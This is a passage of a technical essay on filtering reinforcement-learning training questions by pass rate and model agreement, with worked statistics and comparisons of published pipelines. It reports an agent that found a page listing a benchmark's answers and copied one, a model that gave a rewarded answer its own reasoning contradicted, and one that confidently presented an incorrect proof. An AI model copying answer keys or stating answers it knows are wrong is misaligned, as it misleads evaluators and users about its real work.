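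The clustering depended on the form of the answer, with a correlation close to zero for answers with units and 0.69 for answers with square roots. Xin cautions that some of the clustering may only reflect differences in question difficulty, because errors that are independent within each question still look correlated when easy and hard questions are pooled. Even so, a theory that assumes the eight verdicts in a group are independent will overstate how well their errors average out.

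### What a model's disagreement is worth

A developer needs something other than the pass rate to find the active wrong answers, and the agreement filter uses the answers from the other rollouts. Its reliability depends heavily on how common wrong reference answers are. The numbers in the following example are invented.

A set of 10,000 questions contains 500 with wrong reference answers. A model confidently contradicts the reference answer on 70% of those 500. It also does so on 4% of the 9,500 good questions, where the model is the one that is wrong. The filter therefore flags 350 bad questions and 380 good ones, and only 48% of its flags are right. The model is 17.5 times as likely to contradict a wrong reference answer as a correct one, but good questions outnumber bad ones by 19 to 1. In general, Bayes' rule gives

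P(reference answer wrong | flagged) = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of wrong reference answers, d the share of those that the filter flags, and f the share of good questions that it flags. With the same model, the figure would be 15% in a set with 1% wrong reference answers and 81% in a set with 20%.

The developer can require a second model to give the same contradicting answer before keeping a flag. If the second model has the same rates as the first and errs independently, 245 bad questions and about 15 good ones stay flagged, so 94% of the flags are correct. If it repeats half of the first model's mistakes, 190 good questions stay flagged and the share of correct flags drops to 56%. That share could be as high as 65% if the two models also tended to catch the same bad questions, because more than 245 bad questions would then stay flagged.

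Whether 48% or 56% is good enough depends on what happens to the flagged questions. The next table assumes that the models' answer is correct whenever it contradicts a wrong reference answer.

| What remains wrong | One model | Two independent models | Two models that share half their mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| After dropping flagged questions | 150 of 9,270 (1.6%) | 255 of 9,740 (2.6%) | 255 of 9,565 (2.7%) |
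| After overwriting their reference answers | 530 of 10,000 (5.3%) | 270 of 10,000 (2.7%) | 445 of 10,000 (4.5%) |

If the developer drops the flagged questions, flagging with a single model leaves the cleanest set but also removes 380 good questions, or 4% of the good ones. These will mostly be hard questions, which may be the most useful for training. If the developer instead overwrites the reference answers, using a single model makes the set slightly worse than it was. The new errors are also the worst kind, because each one is an answer that a model gives confidently. If the policy resembles that model, these errors will affect training from the start.

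### How often models make the same mistake

The value of a second model depends on how much its mistakes overlap with those of the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that two models both accept a false claim as

e₁e₂ + r · √(e₁(1 − e₁)) · √(e₂(1 − e₂))

where e₁ and e₂ are the error rates and r is the correlation between the errors. The first term is what independent models would produce. If both error rates are 4%, as in the example above, the first term is only 0.16%, and a correlation of 0.48 is enough to make the second model repeat half of the first one's mistakes.

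Measured correlations come close to that or exceed it. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge true and false claims, and used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. With one type of classifier, the average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and found an average correlation of 0.39. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 current models on mathematics, science and general knowledge questions, and found a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them.

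The table puts these correlations into the two-model example.

| Correlation between errors | Measured by | Good questions flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (independent models) | 15 | 94% |
| 0.26 | Gorbett and colleagues, different families | 110 | 69% |
| 0.36 | Gorbett and colleagues, same family | 147 | 63% |
| 0.39 | Kohli, seven families | 158 | 61% |
| 0.46 | Chen, different families | 183 | 57% |
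| 0.53 | Chen, same family | 208 | 54% |

These figures are rough because the correlations come from other tasks and other error rates. They are also probably too pessimistic for questions with open answers. Two models that are both wrong can give different answers, and then they don't agree with each other against the reference answer.

Models often choose the same wrong answer when the options are limited. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, where random choice would give 33%, and 42% of the time on the other, where it would give 13%. On a set of questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a rate of 87%. A majority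 vote of fifteen models got 84.3% of those questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing a second model from another developer helped little. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of classifier and rose slightly with another. Their classifiers were wrong on roughly a fifth of false claims, so chance produced much of the overlap. At an error rate of 4%, chance produces very little overlap and nearly all of it comes from correlation between the models' errors, so a less similar model should help more. However, Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models have more similar errors, even when their developers and architectures differ.

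Large panels are also less reliable than their size suggests. By the survey-sampling formula, Kohli's nine models carry as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% expected from independent models of the same accuracy. Kohli chose to include many items on which people disagree, so unanimous answers may be right more often in mathematics.

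Chen found that all 67 models missed the same 17 of 330 competition problems (5.2%), while the correlations between pairs of models predicted that they would all miss only 2.3%. The models evidently fail together on some questions in a way that pairwise correlations do not capture.

All these measurements count any departure from the reference answer as a model's error. If a reference answer is wrong, two models that both answer correctly appear to share a mistake. Some of Chen's 17 problems may have a wrong reference answer, or a correct answer in a form that the grader rejects. Shared mistakes and wrong reference answers produce the same data, so the true correlations may be lower than the published ones.

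A developer who uses only one model's rollouts has even less independent evidence. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, examined 50 answers per question from several models on graduate-level science questions with four options. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the questions, and 48% of those repeated answers were wrong. At that level of agreement, the smaller GPT-4.1 mini was wrong on 39% of questions without written reasoning and 28% with it. RLVR rollouts normally contain reasoning, so the lower figure is more relevant. Even with reasoning, eight matching rollouts mainly show that the model is consistent.

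### Majority or unanimity

Brodley and Friedl assumed independent errors when they compared majority and unanimous votes. They also noted that if all the classifiers err on the same examples, a unanimous vote removes as many good examples as a single classifier would. Language models' errors fall somewhere between these two cases.

The next table extends the invented example to three models, each with the same rates as before. In the "half shared" columns, half of each model's mistakes on good questions come from questions that mislead all three in the same way. In all columns, the models catch bad questions independently.

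| Rule | Bad questions kept | Good questions removed, independent | Flags that are right, independent | Good questions removed, half shared | Flags that are right, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 150 | 380 | 48% | 380 | 48% |
| Majority of three | 108 | 44 | 90% | 201 | 66% |
| All three | 329 | 1 | over 99% | 190 | 47% |

If the models make mistakes independently, requiring a unanimous vote removes almost no good questions, which may justify the extra bad ones it keeps. If half of the mistakes are shared, unanimity saves only 11 more good questions than a majority vote and keeps 221 more bad ones. Its flags are then right less often than the majority's, because a unanimous vote discards correct detections that one model missed but keeps every mistake the models share. If half of each model's correct detections are also shared, the majority's flags are still right more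 often, at 64% compared with 54% for unanimity.

A small experiment on 150 competition mathematics questions fits this pattern. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) took the majority answer from sixteen responses by one model and replaced it if enough of eight responses by another model agreed on a different answer. When the second model was the more accurate one, 84% of the replacements corrected an error if the rule required seven of eight responses to agree, compared with 54% if it required all eight. The unanimous cases came from only five questions, so the drop could be chance, but Ma and Zhang found no consistent gain from stricter thresholds with any method they tried.

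### Mistakes that agreement cannot expose

As the tiling question showed, a developer cannot tell from vote counts alone whether the models share a mistake or the reference answer is wrong. No threshold or weighting of the votes changes this. Gorbett and colleagues prove a formal version for pairs of opposite claims. Swapping which claim is true turns agreement on the truth into a shared mistake, but the models' verdicts stay the same. To tell which is the case, a developer needs information from outside the votes or an assumption about how the models err.

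One kind of shared mistake can be detected without any reference answers. If two models both accept that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72, both must be wrong about one of the claims. Depending on the dataset, such contradictions revealed 30 to 78% of the shared errors in the models' text answers, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes. The remaining errors included cases where both models consistently accepted the false claim and rejected the true one.

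A hard question with a correct reference answer can also look exactly like one with an inactive wrong answer. In Ma and Zhang's experiment, when the majority of sixteen responses was wrong, the correct answer appeared among the sixteen only 43% of the time. In the other cases, no response matched the correct reference answer.

If the models make the same mistake as the answer key, their answers match it and nothing flags the question as mislabelled. The table covers eight rollouts on a mislabelled question, where each rollout either repeats the key's mistake or gives the correct answer. The middle column shows the chance that the rollouts include both answers. When they do, a filter that drops always-solved and never-solved questions keeps the question, and training on such a group of rollouts rewards the mistake.

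| Share of rollouts that repeat the key's mistake | Chance that eight rollouts are mixed | Chance that a majority contradicts the key |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 57% | over 99% |
| 0.3 | 94% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 36% |
| 0.7 | 94% | 6% |
| 0.9 | 57% | under 0.1% |

The agreement filter works well when a wrong reference answer matches a mistake that the model makes only occasionally, including many cases that a pass-rate filter would keep. It fails when the model makes that mistake more often than not. If the model makes it 70% of the time, the question looks moderately easy, passes both filters almost every time, and trains the policy to make the mistake even more often. Adding a second model helps only if that model doesn't tend to make the same mistake.

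A different kind of check may help more than extra votes. Ma and Zhang also had each model write eight programs to compute the answer, and replaced the majority answer if at least six programs returned the same alternative. This corrected 2.6 errors per 100 cases and introduced none. Eight more rounds of ordinary reasoning by the same model hardly changed any answers, and when the original majority was wrong, those rounds usually didn't produce a consistent answer.

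## What developers report: their filters, and a model that gave answers it had reasoned were wrong

A developer who filters questions has to choose which model to test them on, how many attempts it gets, and what to do with questions it never solves. Four published accounts of training runs describe these choices in detail. *Magistral* covers Mistral's mathematics questions, and Rastogi and colleagues describe the exam questions used to train their model Aryabhata 2. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) built Guru, a set of questions from six fields, and describe it in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* describes two versions of SR²AM, an agent that can search the web and run Python code.

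| Pipeline | Graders and rollouts per question | Too easy | Too hard | Check on the reference answer | Questions before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magistral, mathematics | Mistral Large 2, then a 24B model trained by RL; 16 each | High pass rate (no figure given) | Never solved | The majority must not contradict it | 501,000 → 38,000 |
| Guru | A weak and a strong model; 16 each | Weak model solves 15 or 16 | Strong model never solves | The weak model must not match it more often than the strong one | 209,600 → 91,900 |
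| Aryabhata 2 | A 120B model, up to 21; then the 20B policy, 4 | Solved 4 of 4 | Kept for the last phase | One match in up to 21 solutions | 1.36 million → 1.25 million, of which 100,000 used |
| SR²AM, first version (non-web) | The policy, up to 16 | Always solved | Never solved | One match | 152,660 → 110,086 |
| SR²AM, second version (non-web) | The policy, up to 8 | Solved 7 or 8 of 8 | Never solved | One match | About 12,900 kept |

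Difficulty filters remove far more data than ordinary cleaning does. Mistral's filter removed 92% of its questions, and the one that Cheng and colleagues used removed 56%. The Allen Institute for AI cleaned the written solutions that its open models learned to imitate in supervised training, and each cleaning step, such as dropping truncated solutions, removed at most about 1% of most datasets (*Olmo 3*, 2025).

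### Grading with a weak model and a strong one

Mistral started with about 699,000 mathematics questions. It removed proofs and multi-part questions, which a program cannot easily check, and rewrote multiple-choice questions so that the model had to produce the answer itself. That left 501,000. An existing model, Mistral Large 2, attempted each question sixteen times, and Mistral dropped the questions it never solved and those it solved most of the time. Mistral then trained a 24-billion-parameter model on the remaining questions by reinforcement learning. This second model is the grader described earlier, and Mistral used its results on the entire original set to choose the final 38,000 questions.

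A single filtering pass with Mistral Large 2 would probably have discarded many good questions. Suppose a weak grader solves a certain kind of hard question 2% of the time and a stronger grader solves it 30% of the time. In sixteen attempts, the weak grader would fail every time on about 72% of these questions, and the stronger one on about 0.3%. Now suppose a set contains 1,500 such questions, plus 300 with wrong reference answers that neither model ever gives. Dropping every question the grader never solves is a crude way to remove wrong reference answers. It would discard all 300 bad questions with either grader, but also about 1,090 good ones with the weak grader and about 5 with the stronger one.

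One weakness of Mistral's method is that it compared majority answers with the reference answers only after training the grader on questions selected by pass rate alone. If some of those questions had wrong reference answers that the model sometimes gave, training would have rewarded those answers, and the grader may have learned to repeat them. Its votes would then support the wrong reference answers. A grader that had never trained on the questions would avoid this problem but might be weaker.

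The pass rates also came from a different model than the policy. The policy, Mistral Medium 3, scored 26.8% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, before training and 73.6% afterwards. Another 24B model that Mistral trained by reinforcement learning alone scored 65.8%. If the grader was about that strong, its pass rates were closer to those of the finished policy than to those of the policy at the start. Filtering with such a grader keeps questions that remain useful late in training, but also leads to more failed groups early on. As training progressed, Mistral also added harder questions that it had earlier filtered out or removed questions that the policy now always solved.

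Cheng and colleagues filtered questions using the pass rates of two models, a weak one (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) and a strong one (a 30B model from the newer Qwen3 family). They dropped questions that the weak model solved at least fifteen times in sixteen, since a model would learn little from them. They also dropped questions that the strong model never solved, which may be ambiguous or mislabelled, or may need outside tools or extreme numerical precision. Finally, they dropped questions that the weak model solved more often than the strong one, which they regard as a sign of a wrong reference answer.

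They added stricter rules for mathematics and science. In mathematics, they also dropped a question if the strong model solved it at least 75% of the time and led the weak model by at most six successes in sixteen attempts. In science, they required a lead of at least eight. The next table applies these rules to invented results.

| Weak model | Strong model | Most fields | Mathematics | Science |
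|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15/16 | 16/16 | Drop | Drop | Drop |
| 8/16 | 13/16 | Keep | Drop | Drop |
| 4/16 | 12/16 | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| 1/16 | 6/16 | Keep | Keep | Drop |
| 5/16 | 2/16 | Drop | Drop | Drop |
| 0/16 | 0/16 | Drop | Drop | Drop |

A filter based on the policy's own pass rate would treat the second row very differently. Cheng and colleagues trained a 7B and a 32B model from the same family as the weak grader. If the 7B policy solves a question half the time, nearly every group of eight rollouts provides a gradient. The mathematics rule still drops the question, because Cheng and colleagues use the gap between the two graders to measure how much a model can still learn from it. They could do without such questions because 54,400 of the 118,200 mathematics questions remained.

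The science rule also works as an agreement filter. If the strong model leads by at least eight successes in sixteen, it has matched the reference answer in at least half of its attempts, so a majority of its answers cannot contradict the reference. Cheng and colleagues chose a strict rule because the science questions were noisier and a model, not a program, judged the answers. Only 3,600 of 31,700 science questions passed. The rule makes the reward more reliable, but it also removes hard questions that even the strong model solves less than half the time.

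### How wrong reference answers get through

Cheng and colleagues drop questions on which the weak model matches the labelled answer more often than the strong model does. This rule targets some mislabelled questions that an agreement filter misses because the models repeat the wrong answer. They suspect that the weak model saw the flawed question and its wrong answer in earlier training and memorised both. If the weak model gives the wrong answer half the time and the strong model gives it one time in ten, the rule drops the question over 99% of the time, but it does so less than half the time if both models give that answer equally often.

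The same rule removes some good questions by chance. If both models have a true pass rate of 50% on a question, the weak model scores higher in 43% of cases. If the weak model's true rate is 40% and the strong model's is 60%, the weak model still scores higher in 9% of cases. Cheng and colleagues could have kept more of these questions by dropping a question only when the weak model led by several successes.

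Rastogi and colleagues used a more lenient check. They generated solutions with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and accepted a reference answer if a second model judged that any solution matched it. This keeps hard questions that GPT-OSS-120B rarely solves, but it also gives a wrong reference answer up to 21 chances to be matched. If GPT-OSS-120B gives that wrong answer in 5% of its solutions, at least one of 21 will match 66% of the time. On a multiple-choice question, it can also match a wrong reference answer by guessing.

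Most of the risk comes from the second and third rounds, which retry the questions still unconfirmed. Suppose that 5% of the reference answers are wrong and the model repeats each mistake in 5% of its solutions. Rastogi and colleagues report that the first round accepts 80% of all questions. Under these assumptions, only 0.3% of those have a wrong reference answer. The later rounds accept another 12% of all questions, and about a quarter of those have a wrong reference answer. The check therefore lowers the share of wrong reference answers only from 5% to 3.6%.

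These late acceptances are also more likely to end up in the training set, because the next filter favours hard questions. Rastogi and colleagues had the 20B policy attempt each question four times. They used about 5,000 questions it always solved for the opening phase, 80,000 it sometimes solved for the main phase and 15,000 it never solved for the last phase. They then raised the group size from 64 to 128 for the last phase so that the policy would find rare correct solutions. But a larger group is also more likely to contain rare mistakes. A wrong answer that the policy gives in 5% of its rollouts appears at least once in 34% of groups of eight and 96% of groups of 64.

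This check ignores useful evidence in the solutions that did not match. When the first matching solution comes after nineteen failures, the question is probably just hard if the nineteen answers all differ, but the reference answer should be rechecked if they are all the same. Rastogi and colleagues had already generated these solutions, so counting their answers would have required no further sampling.

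A developer can also keep checking reference answers during training. *DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the Chinese company Ant Group and several universities that pauses training at intervals to sample answers without updating the policy. It records each question's majority answer and pass rate over time. If a stable majority answer contradicts the reference answer and meets a reliability rule, the system proposes a correction for the next training round. It saves corrections in a new version of the dataset with a list of the changes, so a person can inspect or reverse them. But if the policy confidently makes a mistake, the stable majority answer can be wrong.

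### Questions for agents that search the web

SR²AM answers mathematics and science questions, as well as questions that require web searches. For the non-web questions, its developers measured pass rates with the policy itself, just before reinforcement learning. For the first version, they sampled up to sixteen rollouts per question, stopping early if they saw both correct and incorrect answers.

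This screening took more rollouts than the training run. The filter removed about 42,600 of 152,660 non-web questions. Even if several thousand of those had already gone to supervised training, and every question that passed needed only two rollouts, the screening took about 800,000 rollouts. The training run lasted 400 steps, with 128 questions per step and eight rollouts per question, for a total of 409,600 rollouts. An unfiltered run of the same length would have used at most about 115,000 rollouts on the removed questions. However, the developers chose the filter to avoid slowing down the training run, not to reduce total rollouts. They worried that generating extra groups during training and discarding the useless ones would slow it down, and they saw no better results when they tried that method.

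For the second version, the policy was already stronger before reinforcement learning, so they tightened the rule to require at least one success and at least two failures in eight rollouts. They also filtered the data in two batches. The first covered about half of the data and, together with web questions, gave a set of 20,701. The first 160 training steps used 20,480 questions, almost one full pass over this set. They then filtered more data with the partly trained model and used it for the last 40 steps. Filtering in two batches makes the pass rates less outdated, but it doesn't reduce the computation needed to screen each question.

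Web questions needed a different filter because each rollout involves many searches and page visits. The developers had a larger model answer each question 32 times without tools, and kept the question if fewer than 30% of the answers were right. Of 288,173 web questions, 124,596 passed. This filter removes questions that a model can answer from memory, but it sets no minimum pass rate. Questions with wrong reference answers usually have pass rates near zero, so the filter keeps them along with the hard questions.

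When an agent can search the web, a match with the reference answer is also weaker evidence that the answer is correct. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* includes an evaluation transcript in which the trained model was asked how many non-native crocodiles people found in Florida from 2000 through 2020. The model counted six Nile crocodiles and one Morelet's crocodile in a government database, then found a web page listing the benchmark's recorded answers and changed its answer from seven to six. The developers count this as a success for checking an authoritative source. Whichever number is right, the model's answer doesn't independently support the reference answer, because the model copied that answer. If this happened during filtering, one such match would be enough to keep a mislabelled question.

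### Tests instead of answers

For programming tasks, Mistral checked each group of programs against 20 randomly chosen tests and gave the main reward only to programs that passed all of them. If a task has 100 tests and one is wrong, one group in five will be checked against the wrong test, and every correct program in that group will fail. Mistral corrected or discarded suspect tests and ended up with 35,000 programming tasks.

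*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes a related filter for machine-generated tests, based on solutions already known to be correct. The filter drops a test if more than 20% of these solutions run out of time on it, or if more than 40% crash or give the wrong output. It can remove at most 25% of a task's generated tests for timeouts and 30% of the remainder for crashes or wrong output, so at least 52.5% remain. The limits matter because removing a test can let wrong programs pass as well as correct ones.

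Pass-rate filters may leave few usable bug-fixing tasks from real software projects. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes filtering such tasks for supervised training, with three to twelve attempts at each. Most tasks were either always or never solved. The small number of attempts may explain part of this, since a task with a true pass rate of 80% is solved in all three of three attempts 51% of the time. Some of the never-solved tasks may also have tests that reject correct fixes, a problem OpenAI found when it audited an evaluation set.

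Mistral also tried to learn from groups in which every program fails, by rewarding each program for the share of tests it passed. Two failing programs could then earn different rewards, which gave the model a gradient to learn from. Training discarded a third as much data. But after 250 steps, the 24B model scored 2% lower on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, than a model trained with all-or-nothing rewards. Mistral's report, *Magistral*, suggests that partial rewards may reinforce wrong programs.

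### A model that worked out 24 and answered 48

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.6 describes what can happen when a wrong reference answer stays in the training set. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from much of the training process. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, summarised them and rated the summaries for surprising or worrying behaviour. One of the most common patterns was "answer thrashing", Anthropic's term for the model going back and forth between two answers. Anthropic had already seen this in the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5.

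The card includes excerpts from the model's work on a geometry problem about the area of a triangle. The model reached the equation −½S = −12, which gives S = 24, but wrote 48. It corrected this to 24, then wrote 48 again. This happened several times, and the model's text became increasingly agitated and blamed a demon. Near the end, the model derived 24 once more but gave 48 as its final answer.

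The correct answer is 24. According to Anthropic, training had mistakenly given a higher reward for 48, and thrashing often occurred on problems with a wrong reference answer. Anthropic traced the model's answer to an internal feature that promotes writing "48" and was already active while the model read the problem. A second tool, which translates a model's internal activity into words, described the problem as a classic one with the standard answer 48. Both results suggest that the model had memorised the wrong answer and recalled it before reasoning.

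This is good evidence about where the 48 came from in this transcript, but weaker evidence about thrashing in general. Anthropic says only that the wrong reward "seems to have" set up the conflict. It doesn't say how many thrashing cases had wrong reference answers, or report retraining the model with the correct answer to see whether the behaviour disappears.

GRPO could produce such a conflict, and so could Anthropic's algorithm if it works similarly. The model must have answered 48 at least once for training to reward that answer. If only one rollout in eight did so, training would strongly favour that rollout over the seven that answered 24, as in the example about primes below 30. Over many updates, the model would answer 48 more and more often. Since only the final answer earns the reward, its reasoning could still lead to 24.

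So whether a filter catches this question depends on when the developer applies it. Before training, most rollouts would probably have ended in 24, and an agreement filter would have flagged the question. Once most rollouts end in 48, an agreement filter that uses the policy's own answers no longer flags it. A pass-rate filter eventually drops the question as too easy, but by then the model has already learned to answer 48. A developer can reduce this risk by checking reference answers with a model from before the training run. Comparing the model's final answer with the one its reasoning supports could also reveal the problem while the two still differ.

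In the system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurred in roughly 0.01% of training transcripts, about 70% less often than with Opus 4.6. This implies a rate of about 0.03% for Opus 4.6. In most cases the newer model recovered and completed the task, but occasionally it gave up and returned an empty answer.

Anthropic has since found thrashing in other situations, such as on the names of variables in code, and concluded that wrong reference answers are not always the cause. It now suggests that the model may have memorised sequences of text more generally. Neither card gives the share of cases that involve a wrong reference answer, so it is unclear how much of the behaviour comes from mislabelled questions.

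The Mythos Preview card also says that Anthropic sometimes used signs of negative emotion in the model to find and fix badly framed training tasks, a method that depends on neither pass rates nor agreement. In one transcript, the model tried to prove an inequality that could not be proved as stated. Internal activity that Anthropic associates with desperation rose as the attempts failed, and the model finally presented an incorrect proof with confidence. Such signals could help a person find a broken task even when it has no reference answer. However, Anthropic also saw frustration when the model repeatedly failed at tasks in general, so a filter based on it could also flag good hard questions.

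### What the reported numbers cannot settle

The rate of thrashing doesn't measure the rate of wrong reference answers, because some thrashing has other causes and many wrong reference answers, including all the inactive ones, would never produce it. If training changes the reasoning as well as the final answer, the model's reasoning may support the wrong result with no sign of conflict. The Opus 4.6 card gives a larger figure, 0.5% of reinforcement learning episodes, for activity of an internal feature for panic and anxiety. That feature was also active in many long stretches of reasoning with no visible distress.

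The pipeline reports rarely show what the filters contributed. Mistral writes that reinforcement learning benefits from a small set of very clean and difficult questions. Its controlled experiments vary the mix of mathematics and code, the batch size and the scaling of advantages, but none compares training on the 38,000 filtered questions with training on the 501,000 before filtering. Mistral also doesn't report how many questions it dropped as too easy, how many as never solved, and how many because the majority contradicted the reference answer. The last number would have been especially useful, even though some of those reference answers would have been correct.

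Rastogi and colleagues show that Aryabhata 2 outperforms the model it started from, but that gain comes from the whole training process. We can't tell from this comparison whether the filter helped, did nothing or held the model back.

A few reports compare training with and without filtering, including *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which tests a pass-rate filter. Cheng and colleagues found that difficulty filtering improved results within a field but harmed transfer to others. With DE-Venus, Yang and colleagues removed 28% of the examples for a medical empathy task, and the model scored within 1.9 points of one trained on the full set. In safety training, they kept between 13% and 30.7% of the relevant data, preserved the main safety scores and reached a stable result in 63 to 75% fewer steps. These results suggest that developers can often train on much less data. They don't show that the remaining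 reference answers are more accurate, because a model can keep its benchmark scores while learning wrong answers to particular questions.

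## Training experiments that vary how hard the questions are

A pass-rate filter can reduce the computation needed to reach a given score, or it can lead to a better final model. Most published experiments compare filters after the same number of training steps. This favours online filters, which may generate several groups of rollouts for each group used in training, so a fair comparison has to count the discarded rollouts too.

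### Keeping questions solved one to four times in eight

*INTELLECT-2* describes a test of an offline filter. The company Prime Intellect trained a 7B reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a public set of mathematics questions, and the average reward barely rose. The reward rose clearly when the company kept only the questions that the model had solved in one to four of eight attempts before training.

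Prime Intellect published the two reward curves but no scores on a common test. Curves like these exaggerate the effect of a filter, because each one averages over a different set of questions. Suppose that 30% of a set falls inside the band, with an average pass rate of 0.3, and that the model always or never solves the rest. If training raises the pass rate inside the band to 0.5, the filtered curve rises by 0.20 and the unfiltered one by 0.06, although the model has learned the same thing. The filter probably sped up learning, but the experiment doesn't show by how much, or whether the final model was better. It also doesn't show whether it helped to drop questions with five to seven successes, which still produce plenty of mixed groups.

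Prime Intellect then used the 7B model's pass rates to choose questions for its main training run. That run started from a stronger 32B model, which could probably already answer some of the questions that the 7B model often got wrong. If the company screened all 285,000 questions in its final dataset with eight rollouts each, screening took 2.28 million rollouts. The main run would generate about that many in 557 steps, though each rollout from the smaller model needed much less compute.

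The main run also used an online filter, which kept sampling until every group in the batch had non-zero advantages. Prime Intellect regarded the extra rollouts as convenient because volunteers around the world generated them on their own machines, and a larger workload let more volunteers take part. For a developer who pays for every rollout, the extra ones would add to the cost of training.

### No filter, offline filters and online filters on one model

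Bae and colleagues ran a more complete comparison. They used 1,107 worked solutions to teach Qwen2.5-3B to write out its reasoning, then trained copies of it with GRPO on mathematics questions, changing only the filter between copies. Training lasted 256 steps, with 16 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question. They tested the models on five mathematics benchmarks.

Their mildest two-sided online filter drops every uniform group and samples a replacement. This rule is called dynamic sampling and comes from DAPO, a 2025 training recipe. Stricter versions also drop groups with pass rates close to 0 or 1.

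| Filter | Average score (%) | Groups generated per group used |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 20.2 | |
| None | 26.3 | 1 |
| Offline, 20–80%, starting policy's pass rates | 26.3 | 1, plus screening |
| Offline, 20–80%, pass rates from an outside 7B model | 28.4 | 1, plus screening |
| Online, drops always-solved only | 24.2 | 1.2 |
| Online, drops never-solved only | 24.9 | 1.5 |
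| Online, drops both | 27.3 | 2 |
| Online, 10–90% | 28.4 | 2.3 |
| Online, 20–80% | 29.8 | 3.3 |
| Online, 30–70% | 30.1 | 4.3 |
| Online, 40–60% | 29.9 | 10 |

The last column is a rough estimate, because Bae and colleagues don't report how many groups they discarded. It assumes that a third of all groups have no correct answers, a sixth have only correct answers, and the rest are spread evenly over one to fifteen correct answers. That is close to the mixture Koyluoglu found with a 1.7B model.

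With the 30–70% filter, the final model scored 3.8 points higher than without a filter. On a 7B model, the same filter raised the average from 39.6% to 41.8%. Dropping only the uniform groups helped much less, adding 1.0 point on the 3B model (1.8 if recomputed from the five printed scores, whose average differs slightly from the printed one) and 0.3 points on the 7B model.

Filtering also let the policy learn in fewer steps. With the 40–60% filter, it passed the unfiltered run's best score on held-out questions in less than half as many steps. Filtered training could also reach that score in fewer hours, but the 40–60% filter needed so many rollouts to fill each batch that training took longer overall. An unfiltered run of 256 steps uses about 65,500 rollouts. By the calculation above, the 30–70% filter would need about 280,000 and the 40–60% filter about 655,000.

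Bae and colleagues didn't test unfiltered training with the same number of rollouts as training with the 30–70% filter. Training for longer might not have helped, since they report that gains levelled off after about 128 steps. But the unfiltered run could have used four times as many questions in each step, which would have made the comparison fairer.

The results of the one-sided filters are hard to explain. When only always-solved groups were dropped, the final score was 2.1 points lower than without a filter. Dropping them should at worst have no effect, since those groups contribute no gradient and their replacements sometimes do.

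One possible cause is that Bae and colleagues also rewarded format and the use of English, so groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong can still produce a gradient. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so if sixteen rollouts are all correct and one loses 0.2 points for a formatting mistake, its advantage is −3.87, the same as if it were the only wrong answer. The same happens in all-wrong groups. Dropping only the always-solved groups therefore fills more of the batch with wrong answers whose rewards differ only because of format or language. If this explanation is right, the two-sided filters helped partly by removing gradients that came only from format and language, and they might help less when correctness is the only reward.

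The other possible cause is chance. The 2024 AIME, one of the five benchmarks, has 30 questions, and each 3B model seems to have answered each question only once. A single AIME answer moves the five-benchmark average by 0.7 points, so differences of a point or two between rows of the table mean little. The overall benefit of two-sided filtering is more credible because it appears with all five bands and again on the 7B model.

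Filtering may also have reduced accuracy on easy questions. On MATH-500, a benchmark with five difficulty levels, the 30–70% filter improved the 3B model's accuracy most at the third and fourth levels, by about eight points each. At the easiest level, accuracy fell from 88.4% to 83.7%, a difference of only two questions out of 43.

### How much the exact band matters

In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested a similar filter on open-ended questions, which have no reference answer. They rewrote users' questions as specific scenarios, and another model scored each response against a list of criteria. They then trained a 32B model for 60 steps on 8,000 questions for which its starting pass rate was between 20% and 50%.

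Without the filter, the model scored 69.7 instead of 76.5 on the hard prompts of ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. That is slightly below the 71.0 it scored before reinforcement learning. On creative writing it scored 56.1 instead of 58.9, still well above its starting score of 51.6.

They also tried bands of 10–30% and 40–60%, and concluded that having a filter matters much more than the exact band. The two tests used different judge models, so their scores aren't on the same scale. The whole method's gain on hard prompts was 2.6 points under the second judge, compared with 5.5 under the first. One way to compare the tests is to calculate what share of the method's gain is lost with each change.

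| Change from the 20–50% band | Gain lost on hard prompts | Gain lost on creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 124% | 38% |
| 10–30% band | 50% | 86% |
| 40–60% band | 35% | 47% |

By this measure, the conclusion holds for hard prompts but not for creative writing, where both alternative bands lost more than using no filter did. The 10–30% band contained only 3,500 questions, so some of its loss may come from having less data. On a test of legal reasoning, both alternative bands did slightly better than the default.

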